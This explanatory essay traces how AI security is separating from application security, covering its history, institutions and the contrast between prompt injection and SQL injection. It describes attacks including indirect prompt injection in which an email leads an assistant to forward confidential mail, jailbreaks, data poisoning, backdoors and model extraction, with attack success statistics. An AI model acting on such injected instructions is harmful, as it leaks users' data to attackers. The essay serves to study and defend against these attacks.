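# AI security as a discipline: its separation from application security, and the training and careers forming around it

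## What is AI security, and what is it being separated from?

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems, their data and their users from deliberate attack or manipulation. Since about 2023 it has acquired its own job titles, certificates, courses and published lists of threats. Practitioners disagree about whether it is a separate discipline. Some hold that AI systems fail under attack in ways that older security work never faced, and that their defenders need separate training. Others see it as application security, the established practice of securing software, applied to a new kind of software. The answer affects whom companies hire to protect AI products and what students who want that job should learn.

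### Application security

Application security (AppSec) means finding, fixing and preventing exploitable flaws in software, from design to operation. Its routine work includes threat modelling, in which a team writes down what it wants to protect, from whom, and what the attacker can see and do, ideally before anyone writes code. In code review, people or automated tools read the source code for mistakes an attacker could use. Testers attack the running program with malformed or hostile input to see how it misbehaves. Patching replaces flawed code, much of it in the third-party libraries that most applications depend on. Access control limits what each user and each program may read or change.

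SQL injection, a long-standing flaw in web applications, shows how these activities fit together. Many applications keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a program builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a search box. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the query does, and perhaps read other customers' records. A reviewer can spot the pasting in the source code, and a tester can trigger the fault with a stray quotation mark. The developer can then fix it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. *The Challenges of AI Security Begin With Defining It* (Bargury, 2024) calls SQL injection "for all practical purposes a solved problem" for developers who use a modern framework as intended.

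### Defining AI security

The same essay is much less sure about AI. Michael Bargury, co-founder and chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, wrote in March 2024 that nobody really knew yet what security for AI meant, because nobody knew what AI development meant. Security specialisms usually form after the technology has matured, as they did for networks, web applications and the cloud, and AI was still changing too fast. Bargury could nonetheless make out four problems that people were calling AI security:

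- visibility, or knowing which teams in an organisation use or build AI applications
- data leak prevention, such as stopping staff from pasting confidential text into a public chatbot
- control of the model, whose input mixes the developer's instructions with text from users
- building secure applications in which an AI system takes a chain of actions on someone's behalf.

Different people are responsible for these four. The first two resemble what corporate security teams already do for other software, while the last two fall to whoever builds the product. Bargury was unsure whether the four would merge easily. He co-founded Zenity, which sells security products, so he has a stake in how the market defines its categories, but the confusion was real and lasted. Cisco (2025), which also sells security products, still found in December 2025 that researchers, policymakers and practitioners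 defined the term inconsistently.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI security as a system's resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. These attacks threaten three properties that security engineers have long used: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read what they should not), integrity (nobody can improperly alter the system or its data) and availability (the system works when its users need it). In their account, a security problem requires a valuable asset, an adversary who wants to harm or misuse it, and a weakness that the adversary can exploit. These properties and conditions apply equally to a payroll system, but the assets particular to AI include the training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers it acquired in training.

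AI for security, by contrast, means using AI as a tool in cyber defence or attack. An analyst who has a model search network logs for intruders is using AI for security, while an engineer who stops outsiders from corrupting that model is doing AI security. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes roughly this distinction between "security of AI" and "security through AI", though its first category also includes defence against attackers who use AI. A preliminary draft that NIST released in December 2025 treats that work as a separate area, alongside securing AI systems and using AI in defence, and presents the three as overlapping. The distinction matters when reading job figures or course catalogues, which sometimes count all of this under one heading.

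AI safety is the prevention of harm from AI systems, including harm that no attacker intends. Lin and colleagues explain how it differs from security with the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the recipient recomputes to see whether noise has changed anything. This works because noise does not adapt to the defence. An adversary can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. A self-driving car may be safe in ordinary traffic but open to remote hacking, while a medical system with excellent protection against data theft may give biased advice. Safety and security also overlap, since an attacker who takes over the car can crash it. Lin and colleagues reserve "safety" for unintended harm, but other writers use the word more broadly.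 The International AI Safety Report of 2025, for example, counts malicious use of AI as a safety matter.

Another neighbour is adversarial machine learning, the research field that studies attacks on learning systems and defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by NIST, counts more than 11,000 references posted online between 2021 and July 2024. It confines the field to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. It excludes inaccuracy and other failures without an attacker, and leaves attacks on the platforms that models run on to traditional cybersecurity. AI security has to cover those platform attacks, because a thief who guesses an administrator's password and copies a model's weights has still stolen the model. AI security is therefore broader than adversarial machine learning,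 and some of what it adds is work that application security already does.

### An email assistant and its weak points

A company might give its employees an assistant that reads their incoming mail, searches company documents and can send messages. The assistant is built around a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. An employee logs in through a web page and asks for a summary of the morning's mail and a reply to a supplier. Ordinary software then combines the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request, the emails and any documents the search found into a prompt, the text that the model will process. The model returns text that contains an answer for the employee and may also contain a command to a tool, such as "send this message to this address", which ordinary software carries out.

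An attacker could go after any of the assistant's parts.

| Part | One attack on it | Kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Web interface | An email contains a script, the page displays the email without disarming the script, and the reader's browser runs it (cross-site scripting) | Familiar software flaw |
| Login | An attacker steals the token that keeps an employee logged in, and carries on as that employee | Familiar software flaw |
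| Document store | The search skips a permission check and returns salary files to anyone who asks | Familiar software flaw |
| Model | Someone with an account sends a great many queries and trains a copy on the answers | Acts through the model |
| Training data | An outsider plants messages in the mail archive that the company uses to train the model further | Acts through the model |
| Tools | An incoming email contains instructions, and the model responds by commanding the mail tool to forward confidential messages | Acts through the model |

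The attack on the tools closely follows a scenario in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* from OWASP, a volunteer community best known for its lists of the worst risks in web software. A developer wants an assistant that summarises mail, and picks a plug-in that can also send it. A malicious email leads the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP's recommendations include using a plug-in that can only read mail. This is ordinary access control, and it works there because the assistant didn't need to send mail. The company's assistant does, so its developers would need another limit, perhaps an employee's approval for each message. Such attacks rank near the top of the list that OWASP (2026) published in August 2026 for applications built on language models, with prompt injection first and excessive agency third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates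 top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

The table's right-hand column simplifies what happens in practice. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) compared the ten risks in OWASP's 2025 list with the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software flaws, and found counterparts for all but misinformation. They attribute misinformation to how language models generate text rather than to a coding mistake. They match excessive agency with missing authorisation checks, and prompt injection with SQL injection and cross-site scripting, though one of the entries they give for prompt injection is specific to language models. These matches show that the attacks work by similar mechanisms, but not whether the same fixes work for them.

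Some attacks combine the two kinds of flaw. Suppose the assistant answers questions about customers by having the model write SQL queries. An incoming email could then steer the model into writing a harmful query, which would amount to SQL injection even though nobody had typed any SQL. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) treats prompt injection as a way for attackers to reach classical web flaws. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) offers a workable rule, which is to count an old flaw as a language-model problem only when the model changes the attack's path or impact. Under that rule, the harmful query counts as a language-model problem, while the stolen login token remains a matter for ordinary software security.

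### Five attacks that act through the model

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered stop signs that vision systems classified as speed limit signs. A spammer who rewords a message until the filter lets it through is doing the same thing. In data poisoning, the attacker plants material in the training data to change how the finished model behaves. One variety, the backdoor, leaves the model working normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose. Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it.

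Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. It works because the application combines untrusted text and the developer's instructions in a single prompt. Developers have no fix for it as reliable as the one for SQL injection. The attacker may type the text directly or, in indirect prompt injection, hide it in an email or document that the model will later process. A jailbreak, which is easily confused with prompt injection, is a user's input that gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. An employee who coaxes an AI assistant into writing a fraudulent invoice has jailbroken it. If a stranger's email makes the assistant leak that employee's mail, the employee is the victim of an indirect prompt injection and may have typed nothing unusual.

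A threat model for any of these attacks has to include some things that a web developer would not normally write down, such as whether the attacker can alter the training data or only send queries, and how much the attacker knows about the model. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge of it and works through the ordinary interface. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but they let defenders test a system against the worst case.

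### Five tests of a separate discipline

A definition cannot show that AI security is a discipline of its own, since anyone can define a term. Five tests give the dispute something firmer to work with:

1. Knowledge: is there a body of knowledge that a competent application security engineer would lack?
2. Methods: do practitioners do anything in their daily work that such an engineer does not?
3. Institutions: does the field have its own conferences, standards groups and research centres?
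4. Credentials: are there qualifications in it, and do employers take them seriously?
5. Jobs: do employers hire people to do this work under its own name?

Lists like this have a mixed record in sociology. Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) traces them to a 1934 book by Carr-Saunders and Wilson, who described professions as organised bodies of experts applying esoteric knowledge to particular cases, with formal training, entry by examination and usually a code of ethics. Later writers kept changing the list. By 1964 Geoffrey Millerson had noticed that the choice of traits often reflected politics. A writer who disliked social work, for example, could easily find a trait that excluded it.

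In *The system of professions*, Abbott argues that occupations compete for work, and that what matters is which of them controls a given kind of work, its "jurisdiction". A jurisdiction falls vacant when new work appears or an older group loses its hold, and other groups then move in. One group may take full control, or it may work under another's supervision. A later review of the book, also titled *The system of professions*, emphasizes Abbott's criterion for a profession, which is the ability to use abstract knowledge to take over new kinds of problem. On this view, the spread of language models opened a vacancy. Application security can try to claim the work by treating prompt injection as another injection flaw, while a new occupation can try to claim it by arguing that the old knowledge is not enough.

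Both sides will describe the work in ways that suit them. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, gave the name boundary-work to picking out certain characteristics of a field to set it apart from its rivals. When the Victorian physicist John Tyndall campaigned for public support of science, he stressed its usefulness and its facts when the rival was religion, and its pure theory when the rival was engineering. According to Gieryn, groups do this to expand into others' territory, shut rivals out, or protect their own autonomy, and disciplines and specialties within science no doubt do it too. A company that sells AI security courses has reason to emphasize what is new about the work, while an established application security firm has reason to emphasize what is old. Gieryn did not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, because science is both practical and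 theoretical. The company and the firm can likewise both be honest, because the email assistant has both kinds of flaw.

A field may pass some of the five tests and fail others. Employers can advertise for AI security engineers before anyone has agreed what they must know, and researchers can study attacks on models for years before any certificate exists. Knowledge and methods deserve the most weight, partly because a firm can invent a job title in an afternoon and a training company can write an examination in a few months. Another reason is Abbott's complaint that earlier sociologists concentrated on associations, licences and codes of ethics and neglected who was actually doing what.

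## How did AI security get its own name and institutions?

AI security mostly developed outside application security. In 2004, university researchers were studying how spammers fool filters, and for about fifteen years academics in machine learning and computer security did most of the work. Corporate security staff took it up around 2019 and 2020. The academics and practitioners came together around 2023, after ChatGPT had brought language models into ordinary products. Application security specialists were a minority of the field's founders, though they founded some of its best-known institutions.

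### Spam filters, 2004 to 2011

Spam filtering gave researchers a learning system that people were actively trying to defeat. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated this as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter gives each word a score, higher for words that are common in spam, and blocks any message whose total passes a threshold. The spammer can change words to get through, but each change can make the message less effective as an advertisement.

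Suppose a message scores four points over the threshold. One change would remove three points at a cost of 2, another would remove two points at a cost of 1, and a third would remove four points at a cost of 4. The spammer should make the first two changes, for a total cost of 3, or give up if a delivered message is worth less than that. Dalvi and colleagues worked out how to compute this strategy for real messages and built a filter that anticipates it. In their experiments, it could greatly outperform a filter that ignored the spammer's strategy. All five were computer scientists at the University of Washington, and they presented the work at a data-mining conference. They were correcting their own field's assumption that data do not change in response to the person analysing them.

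Two years later the question reached computer security. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, used the example of an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic for signs of a break-in. They classified attacks on such a system along three lines:

- whether the attacker influences the training data or only probes the finished system
- whether the attacker cares about one particular input or would settle for any that gets through
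- whether the aim is to slip past the detector or to cause so many errors that administrators switch it off.

The five authors, all from the University of California, Berkeley, applied conventions from security. For instance, they assumed that the attacker knows which learning algorithm the defender uses, which they called standard security practice.

A regular meeting followed, starting in October 2008 with the first AISec workshop, held alongside a large academic security conference. Dirk Balfanz and Jessica Staddon, both security researchers, edited its papers, according to dblp's *Proceedings of the 1st ACM Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence* (2008). The programme mixed what are now two subjects, AI for security and the security of AI. One paper proposed a new kind of captcha, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, while Barreno and others listed open problems in the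 security of machine learning. AISec still covers both subjects, but in separate sessions. At AISec's *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026), held in The Hague in November, the morning sessions covered AI for security, with 15 papers on display, and the afternoon sessions covered the security of AI, with 24.

The research field already had its present name, adversarial machine learning, by 2011, when Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) described it at AISec as "an emerging field of study". Three of the five researchers had also worked on the 2006 paper. One of their examples was an attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from the user's own mail. The attacker sends messages containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words. Once the filter has learned to classify these messages as spam, it treats the same words in legitimate mail as signs of spam, and the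 user may turn it off. The attack worked even when the attacker's messages were a small percentage of the training data.

### From adversarial examples to a conference

Researchers who were not working on security produced the result that made the subject famous. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest pixel changes that would make the network misclassify them. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Changes too small for a person to notice made one well-known network label a range of photographs "ostrich". On handwritten digits, accuracy was still about 50% under random noise strong enough to leave the images barely readable, but tailored changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. Some of the altered images were also misclassified by networks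 trained on different data.

Szegedy and colleagues worked on machine learning at Google, Facebook, New York University and the University of Montreal. They presented the result as a puzzle about how networks generalise, with no mention of spammers or intruders, and suggested that training on the altered images might produce better models.

Many later papers dated the whole field from this discovery, which annoyed people who had worked in it for years. Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, pattern-recognition researchers at the University of Cagliari in Italy, objected in their 2018 paper *Wild Patterns*. They traced the field to Dalvi and colleagues and argued that the deep-learning work had independently rediscovered well-known phenomena. They pointed to AISec, to a 2007 workshop at a leading machine-learning conference and to a 2013 seminar on machine learning for computer security. Biggio and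 Roli had published in the field before it became popular, so an early starting date suited them, but the papers of 2004 to 2011 support their account.

Security and machine-learning researchers got a joint conference, SaTML, in February 2023, chaired by Patrick McDaniel and Nicolas Papernot. The call for papers, *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2022), listed helping to develop "a unified, coherent scientific community" as one of the conference's aims. Papernot's career shows how far the two fields had already mixed. According to TrustAI Deep Indaba's *Keynote Announcement* (2023), Papernot took a doctorate under McDaniel, spent a year at Google Brain, Google's machine-learning research group, and became an associate chair of one of the main academic security conferences.

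From the start, SaTML invited papers on fairness, transparency and interpretability as well as security. The second meeting, in Toronto in 2024, published 34 papers. *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024* (Wyllie, 2024) quotes Papernot saying there that the community, which had begun at other fields' workshops and conferences, now had "its own home". The community got that home nineteen years after the first spam-filter paper.

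### Security practitioners take an interest

Gary McGraw, one of the founders of application security, had spent decades in the field and written one of its first books, *Building Secure Software* (2001), with John Viega. In January 2019 he retired from the software company Synopsys and, with three others, founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small research group in Virginia. McGraw, Bonett and colleagues (2019) set out the institute's programme in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*: a taxonomy of known attacks, a hypothesis about how models represent their inputs, and a general risk analysis of machine-learning systems. Open Philanthropy gave the institute a $150,000 grant through its team on potential risks from advanced AI, which hoped to advance the field of machine-learning security.

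McGraw argued that machine learning was repeating the history of software. In The Parallax's interview *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security (Q&A)*, he rejected the idea that learning algorithms are black boxes: "They're software." *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) describes the 1990s, when hackers exposed one bug after another, the press covered each one, and companies patched it and waited for the next. Application security broke this cycle by examining designs before anyone attacked them, and the institute proposed to do the same for machine learning.

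The risk analysis divides a generic system into nine components, from raw data in the world to the model's outputs, and examines what could go wrong in each. It lists 78 risks. The ten that McGraw and colleagues ranked highest include adversarial examples and data poisoning, but also two problems that don't require an attacker: overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data and performs poorly on new data, and results that nobody can reproduce. The method came from application security, while many of the attacks in the analysis came from the academic literature. When language models spread, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning used the same approach again. Its *BIML Results* describes a January 2024 analysis that adapts the 78 risks to these models.

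In October 2020, Microsoft published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, and eleven other organisations. According to a biography from USENIX, a computing association, the matrix's founder was Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who worked in the security group of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The matrix arranges attackers' techniques by the stage of the attack. It copies the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how intruders behave in corporate networks, so that security analysts don't have to learn a new format.

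Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) argues that existing security teams should protect machine-learning systems: "We think that securing ML systems is an infosec problem." Infosec, short for information security, is the protection of an organisation's data and systems. The same passage calls attacks on machine learning "inherently different" from traditional attacks on corporate networks. Microsoft had also found that real attackers combine the two, using phishing and moving between machines as well as targeting the model. In its survey of 28 businesses, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample is small, and Microsoft sells security tools and so has a reason to publicise the figure, but the survey does suggest that few security teams had yet taken on the work.

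Microsoft had also extended threat modeling, a routine application security practice, so the origins of AI security were mixed even there. Its *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* gives data scientists and security engineers new questions to ask when they write a threat model. Academics and practitioners were in contact before 2023, since the matrix's eleven partners included both the Berryville Institute and the University of Toronto, where Papernot teaches.

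The matrix got its new name in spring 2021. Eidson reports in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* that more organisations joined for version 2.0 and that the matrix became MITRE ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. Christina Liaghati of MITRE said it needed a stronger name to encourage adoption. The new name replaced the researchers' term, "adversarial ML", with "artificial intelligence". Siva Kumar's job title also varied. USENIX lists "Data Cowboy in Azure Security", Eidson gives principal lead for Azure Trustworthy ML, and when MITRE later announced a testing tool for security teams, the title was principal program manager for AI security.

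### 2023

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within months security companies were adding language models to their products. In a 2023 guest post for VentureBeat, Ross Haleliuk, head of product at the security company LimaCharlie, complained that nearly all the discussion was about AI for security, and little of it about securing AI. Haleliuk thought there was "a strong case to be made for a distinct specialization". Start-ups were already selling protection for AI models, although the public record of attacks on them was thin. The post overstated how thin by saying that it did not appear possible to find any news of AI systems being hacked. Internet trolls had publicly taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce bigoted messages in 2016, and McGraw and colleagues had listed Tay as a data-manipulation attack.

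Three institutions appeared in the second half of 2023. OWASP, which had published lists of the worst web flaws since 2003, released the first full version of its Top 10 for language-model applications on 1 August. Steve Wilson, then chief product officer of the application security company Contrast Security, had started the project in May, and several hundred people joined it. The first list put prompt injection at the top and also included weaknesses familiar to application security engineers, such as compromised third-party components. Of the field's founding documents, it has the clearest roots in application security, which supplied its parent organisation, leader and format.

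Later that month DEF CON, the annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, hosted a public red-teaming exercise with White House support. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, supplied language models. More than 2,200 people each had 50 minutes at a laptop to attack the models, without knowing which company had made them. They chose from a board of challenges, as in a capture-the-flag contest, and submitted conversations for judges to score. Some challenges were clearly about security, such as extracting a credit card number the organisers had hidden in the model's instructions. In others, participants had to get the model to produce political misinformation or biased statements about a group of people.

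The mixture reflected the organisers' backgrounds. Sven Cattell, who founded DEF CON's AI Village in 2018, had worked in data science for security products. Rumman Chowdhury had led a team at Twitter that studied the ethics of its algorithms, and Austin Carson worked in technology policy. Most of the contest required no knowledge of software flaws, which helped broaden "red teaming", an old military and security term, to mean any search for harmful output.

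The Software Engineering Institute, a government-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, announced its AI Security Incident Response Team in late 2023. According to Lucariello's *Carnegie Mellon Software Engineering Institute Forms AI Security Incident Response Team*, people can report AI vulnerabilities and attacks to the team, which also researches incidents. The institute's director, Paul Nielsen, called the work a "rapidly emerging discipline" that needed a coordination centre. The team grew, however, out of the institute's existing CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated the repair of vulnerabilities in computer systems generally since 1988.

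AI and conventional red teams remained separate communities despite contact between them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. Every AI paper reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the conventional papers did. The AI teams did not report scanning systems or exploiting ordinary software flaws. Published papers may not represent what commercial testers do for clients, but they suggest that AI red teaming developed with its own researchers and conferences. Sinha and colleagues, several of whom work at Carnegie Mellon, want the two practices to combine.

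### Where the founders came from

| Year | What began | Founders or organisers | Their older field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Formal study of spam-filter evasion | Dalvi and colleagues | Data mining |
| 2006 | Taxonomy of attacks on learning systems | Barreno and colleagues | Academic computer security and systems |
| 2008 | AISec workshop | Balfanz and Staddon | Academic computer security |
| 2013 | Adversarial examples in deep networks | Szegedy and colleagues | Machine learning |
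| 2019 | Berryville Institute | McGraw and three others | Chiefly application security |
| 2020 | Threat Matrix (ATLAS from 2021) | Siva Kumar at Microsoft, with MITRE | Corporate and network security |
| February 2023 | SaTML conference | McDaniel and Papernot | Academic security and machine learning |
| August 2023 | OWASP list for language-model applications | Wilson | Application security |
| August 2023 | DEF CON red-teaming exercise | Cattell, Chowdhury and Carson | Security data science, AI ethics, technology policy |
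| Late 2023 | AI incident team | Software Engineering Institute | Vulnerability coordination |

Only two of the ten rows begin in application security, and both date from 2019 or later. A different selection of events would change the count, but the early research would still be hard to trace to application security. In Abbott's terms, application security moved into a jurisdiction where academics had produced much of the abstract knowledge and hardly anyone was yet doing the practical work. Its methods may still fit, since the people who first described an attack on learning systems may not be the best people to defend a company's email assistant.

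### Two earlier separations

Application security itself separated from network security around 2000. Companies had relied on firewalls, which filter the traffic entering a network. But a web application has to accept traffic from strangers, so an attacker could send SQL injection through the firewall as an ordinary web request. Viega and McGraw's book appeared in 2001, the year Mark Curphey founded OWASP. The new specialists kept penetration testing, access control and design principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder had drawn up in the 1970s, such as giving each program no more privileges than it needs. They also began working on the source code with the developers who wrote it.

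Software security gained acceptance slowly. McGraw told The Parallax that around 2000 "I couldn't convince anyone that it was a good idea". The certification body ISC2 introduced its secure software qualification, the CSSLP, in 2008, about seven years after the first books. In 2009 McGraw and two colleagues published a study of software security programmes at nine large companies, so by then some employers had groups doing the work full time. Job titles are harder to date exactly, because nobody keeps a register of when employers first use them.

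Cloud security moved faster. Amazon began renting out servers by the hour in 2006, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, issued its first guidance in 2009 and a certificate in 2010. ISC2 and the Alliance introduced a more demanding certificate, the CCSP, in 2015, and Amazon introduced its own security certificate in 2018. "Cloud security engineer" and "cloud security architect" became common job titles over the same decade. Much of the content came from network and system security, including logging, encryption, separating one network from another, and controlling who may log in. The new parts were the division of responsibility between the cloud provider and its customer, and the risk that one wrong setting could expose a whole store of data to the internet. Sinha and colleagues cite the cloud as a new technology that conventional red teaming absorbed, and they expect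 red teaming to absorb AI too.

The cloud case also weakens Bargury's suggestion that security specialisms form once a technology has matured, because the Alliance published its guidance only three years after Amazon's service began. The Alliance's early certificate is weaker evidence against the suggestion, because an examination is quick to write.

AI security certificates appeared within a few years of the 2023 OWASP list, a shorter gap than in application security, but about two decades after the work of Dalvi and colleagues. This long research period is the main difference from the two earlier cases. Application security and cloud security began with practitioners who already protected computer systems and found that their tools were no longer enough. AI security had a research literature, a taxonomy of attacks and an annual workshop more than a decade before many companies employed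 anyone to apply this research.

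## What do AI systems need that application security does not supply?

The case for a separate specialism rests on four premises about AI systems, and mostly about language models:

1. A model takes instructions and data in one stream, with no dependable boundary between them.
2. Defences against attacks on it work most of the time, which is different from working.
3. Its flaws can lie in training data and learned parameters, where a developer has no faulty line of code to correct.
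4. Testing it takes repeated trials, a way to grade free-form answers, and some knowledge of how developers train models.

All four claims are largely true, but people dispute how much follows from them. The first two require an application security engineer to give up some habits, which a good course could teach. The third and fourth involve knowledge that would take much longer to acquire. The people who need it are mainly those who train or evaluate models, and most companies only build products on models that others have trained.

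### Instructions and data in one stream

The fix for SQL injection is a parameterised query. The application sends the database a command with a gap in it, in effect "find the customer called ___", and the database treats the visitor's text only as a name to look up. If a visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds nobody. This protection doesn't depend on recognising hostile text, so it also covers inputs that no one has thought of yet.

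Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, published on 12 September 2022. He had noticed that people were building applications on OpenAI's GPT-3 by joining their own instructions and a user's text into one string, just as careless web developers had built SQL queries. He hoped for a similar remedy, in which programs would send the model instructions and data in separate fields. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already had two such fields, but text in the data field could still override the instructions.

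Four days later, Willison's *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) contrasted the problem with SQL injection and other familiar flaws that Willison knew how to beat. "I have no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" Willison wrote. In April 2023 Willison added a note to the first post that called the two-field remedy "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models.

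The difficulty is that a model receives all text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. An application can put markers around the developer's instructions and around a stranger's email, but the markers are tokens too. Developers train models to give more weight to text marked as instructions. That training produces a tendency, which may be strong, rather than a rule like the one the database follows. Willison (2026) describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models could not reliably distinguish privileged text from a user's text and seemed to be influenced by writing style.

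In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, warned against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, groups SQL injection with cross-site scripting and buffer overflows, in which input spills into parts of memory where it can alter what a program does. In each case a system mistakes data for instructions, and the right fix restores the separation between them. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token. If a recruiter uses an AI system to score CVs, for example, a candidate can hide an instruction in a CV to approve it. Researchers are trying to detect such text, mark data more clearly and train models to ignore instructions inside it. David C regards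 all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one, and thinks developers may never fully mitigate the problem.

David C suggests a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In the classic case, published in 1988, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file. An ordinary user named that file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Programmers can repair such a deputy by making it check whose authority it is using. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no such repair removes the risk.

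An application security engineer could fairly answer that a concept from 1988 is hardly evidence for a new discipline. Most of David C's advice is also familiar, such as keeping logs and limiting what a manipulated system can do. On this view, the engineer only needs to learn that nobody can trust a model's output once the model has processed a stranger's text, and the rest is ordinary design.

David C had talked to many experienced security professionals with a background in web applications who wrongly assumed that prompt injection was conceptually similar to SQL injection. Someone who believes this will look for the equivalent of a parameterised query, or buy a product that claims to be one, and then consider the problem solved. They may also expect prompt injection to fade with time, as SQL injection did after peaking around 2010. But database software supported parameterised queries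 for most of that period, and SQL injection persisted because developers were slow to use them. Developers of AI applications have no such fix to adopt. Security teams therefore have to manage prompt injection as a permanent risk, and sometimes have to conclude that a language model is the wrong tool for the job.

The objection still mostly holds. David C's first remedy for the misunderstanding is to make developers aware of it, and the essay notes that many but not all courses on building AI systems already cover prompt injection. A course module can correct this misunderstanding, so it is a reason to train existing staff.

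### Defences that fail some of the time

Suppose a filter stops 99% of prompt injections, and an attacker makes 500 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 0.7%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993, or about 99.3%.

An attacker who sends 500 emails should expect about five to succeed, and sending them costs almost nothing. Better filters help, but even one that stops 99.9% of attempts leaves a patient attacker with reasonable odds.

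| Share of attempts the filter stops | Chance of a success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, and assuming they are can greatly overstate an attacker's chance of success. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 20 would succeed about 98% of the time. The measured figure was only 78.6% even after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. Some situations seem much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who keeps trying in a hard one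 may gain little.

Resending a blocked message may never work, but an attacker who works out why it failed can improve the next one, so the chance of success rises with each attempt. The attacker may also be able to buy the same product and practise on it in private, while the defender has to choose a defence without knowing which attacks it will face. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one and broke through most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attackers can also reuse an attack that succeeds. Anthropic, in a September 2026 report on its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, points out that an attacker who finds an email that works can send it to a thousand inboxes.

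In June 2025, Willison rejected the common argument that a defence that works 99% of the time is still worth having because no security measure is perfect. Parameterised queries protect completely against SQL injection when developers apply them correctly, and a developer who has made a mistake can fix it and restore full protection. Some products claim to catch 95% of prompt injections, but Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade". The comparison is right for injection flaws but doesn't hold for security as a whole. Companies use spam filters and malware scanners alongside other controls, even though both miss things every day.

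A better objection is that failure rates have fallen so far that the sum is no longer alarming. In early 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant an email address and a secret, and invited the public to extract the secret by emailing it. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules. Willison (2026) reports that 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and none succeeded. Later models have done better in developers' tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded when protective software was in place, but the attackers' success rate was 3.7% without it.

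Willison accepted that training had made these attacks much harder, but still advised against any system in which one successful attack could do irreversible damage. The statistics support this caution. Even if the 6,000 failed attempts had been independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 500 more attempts would have a 22% chance of at least one success.

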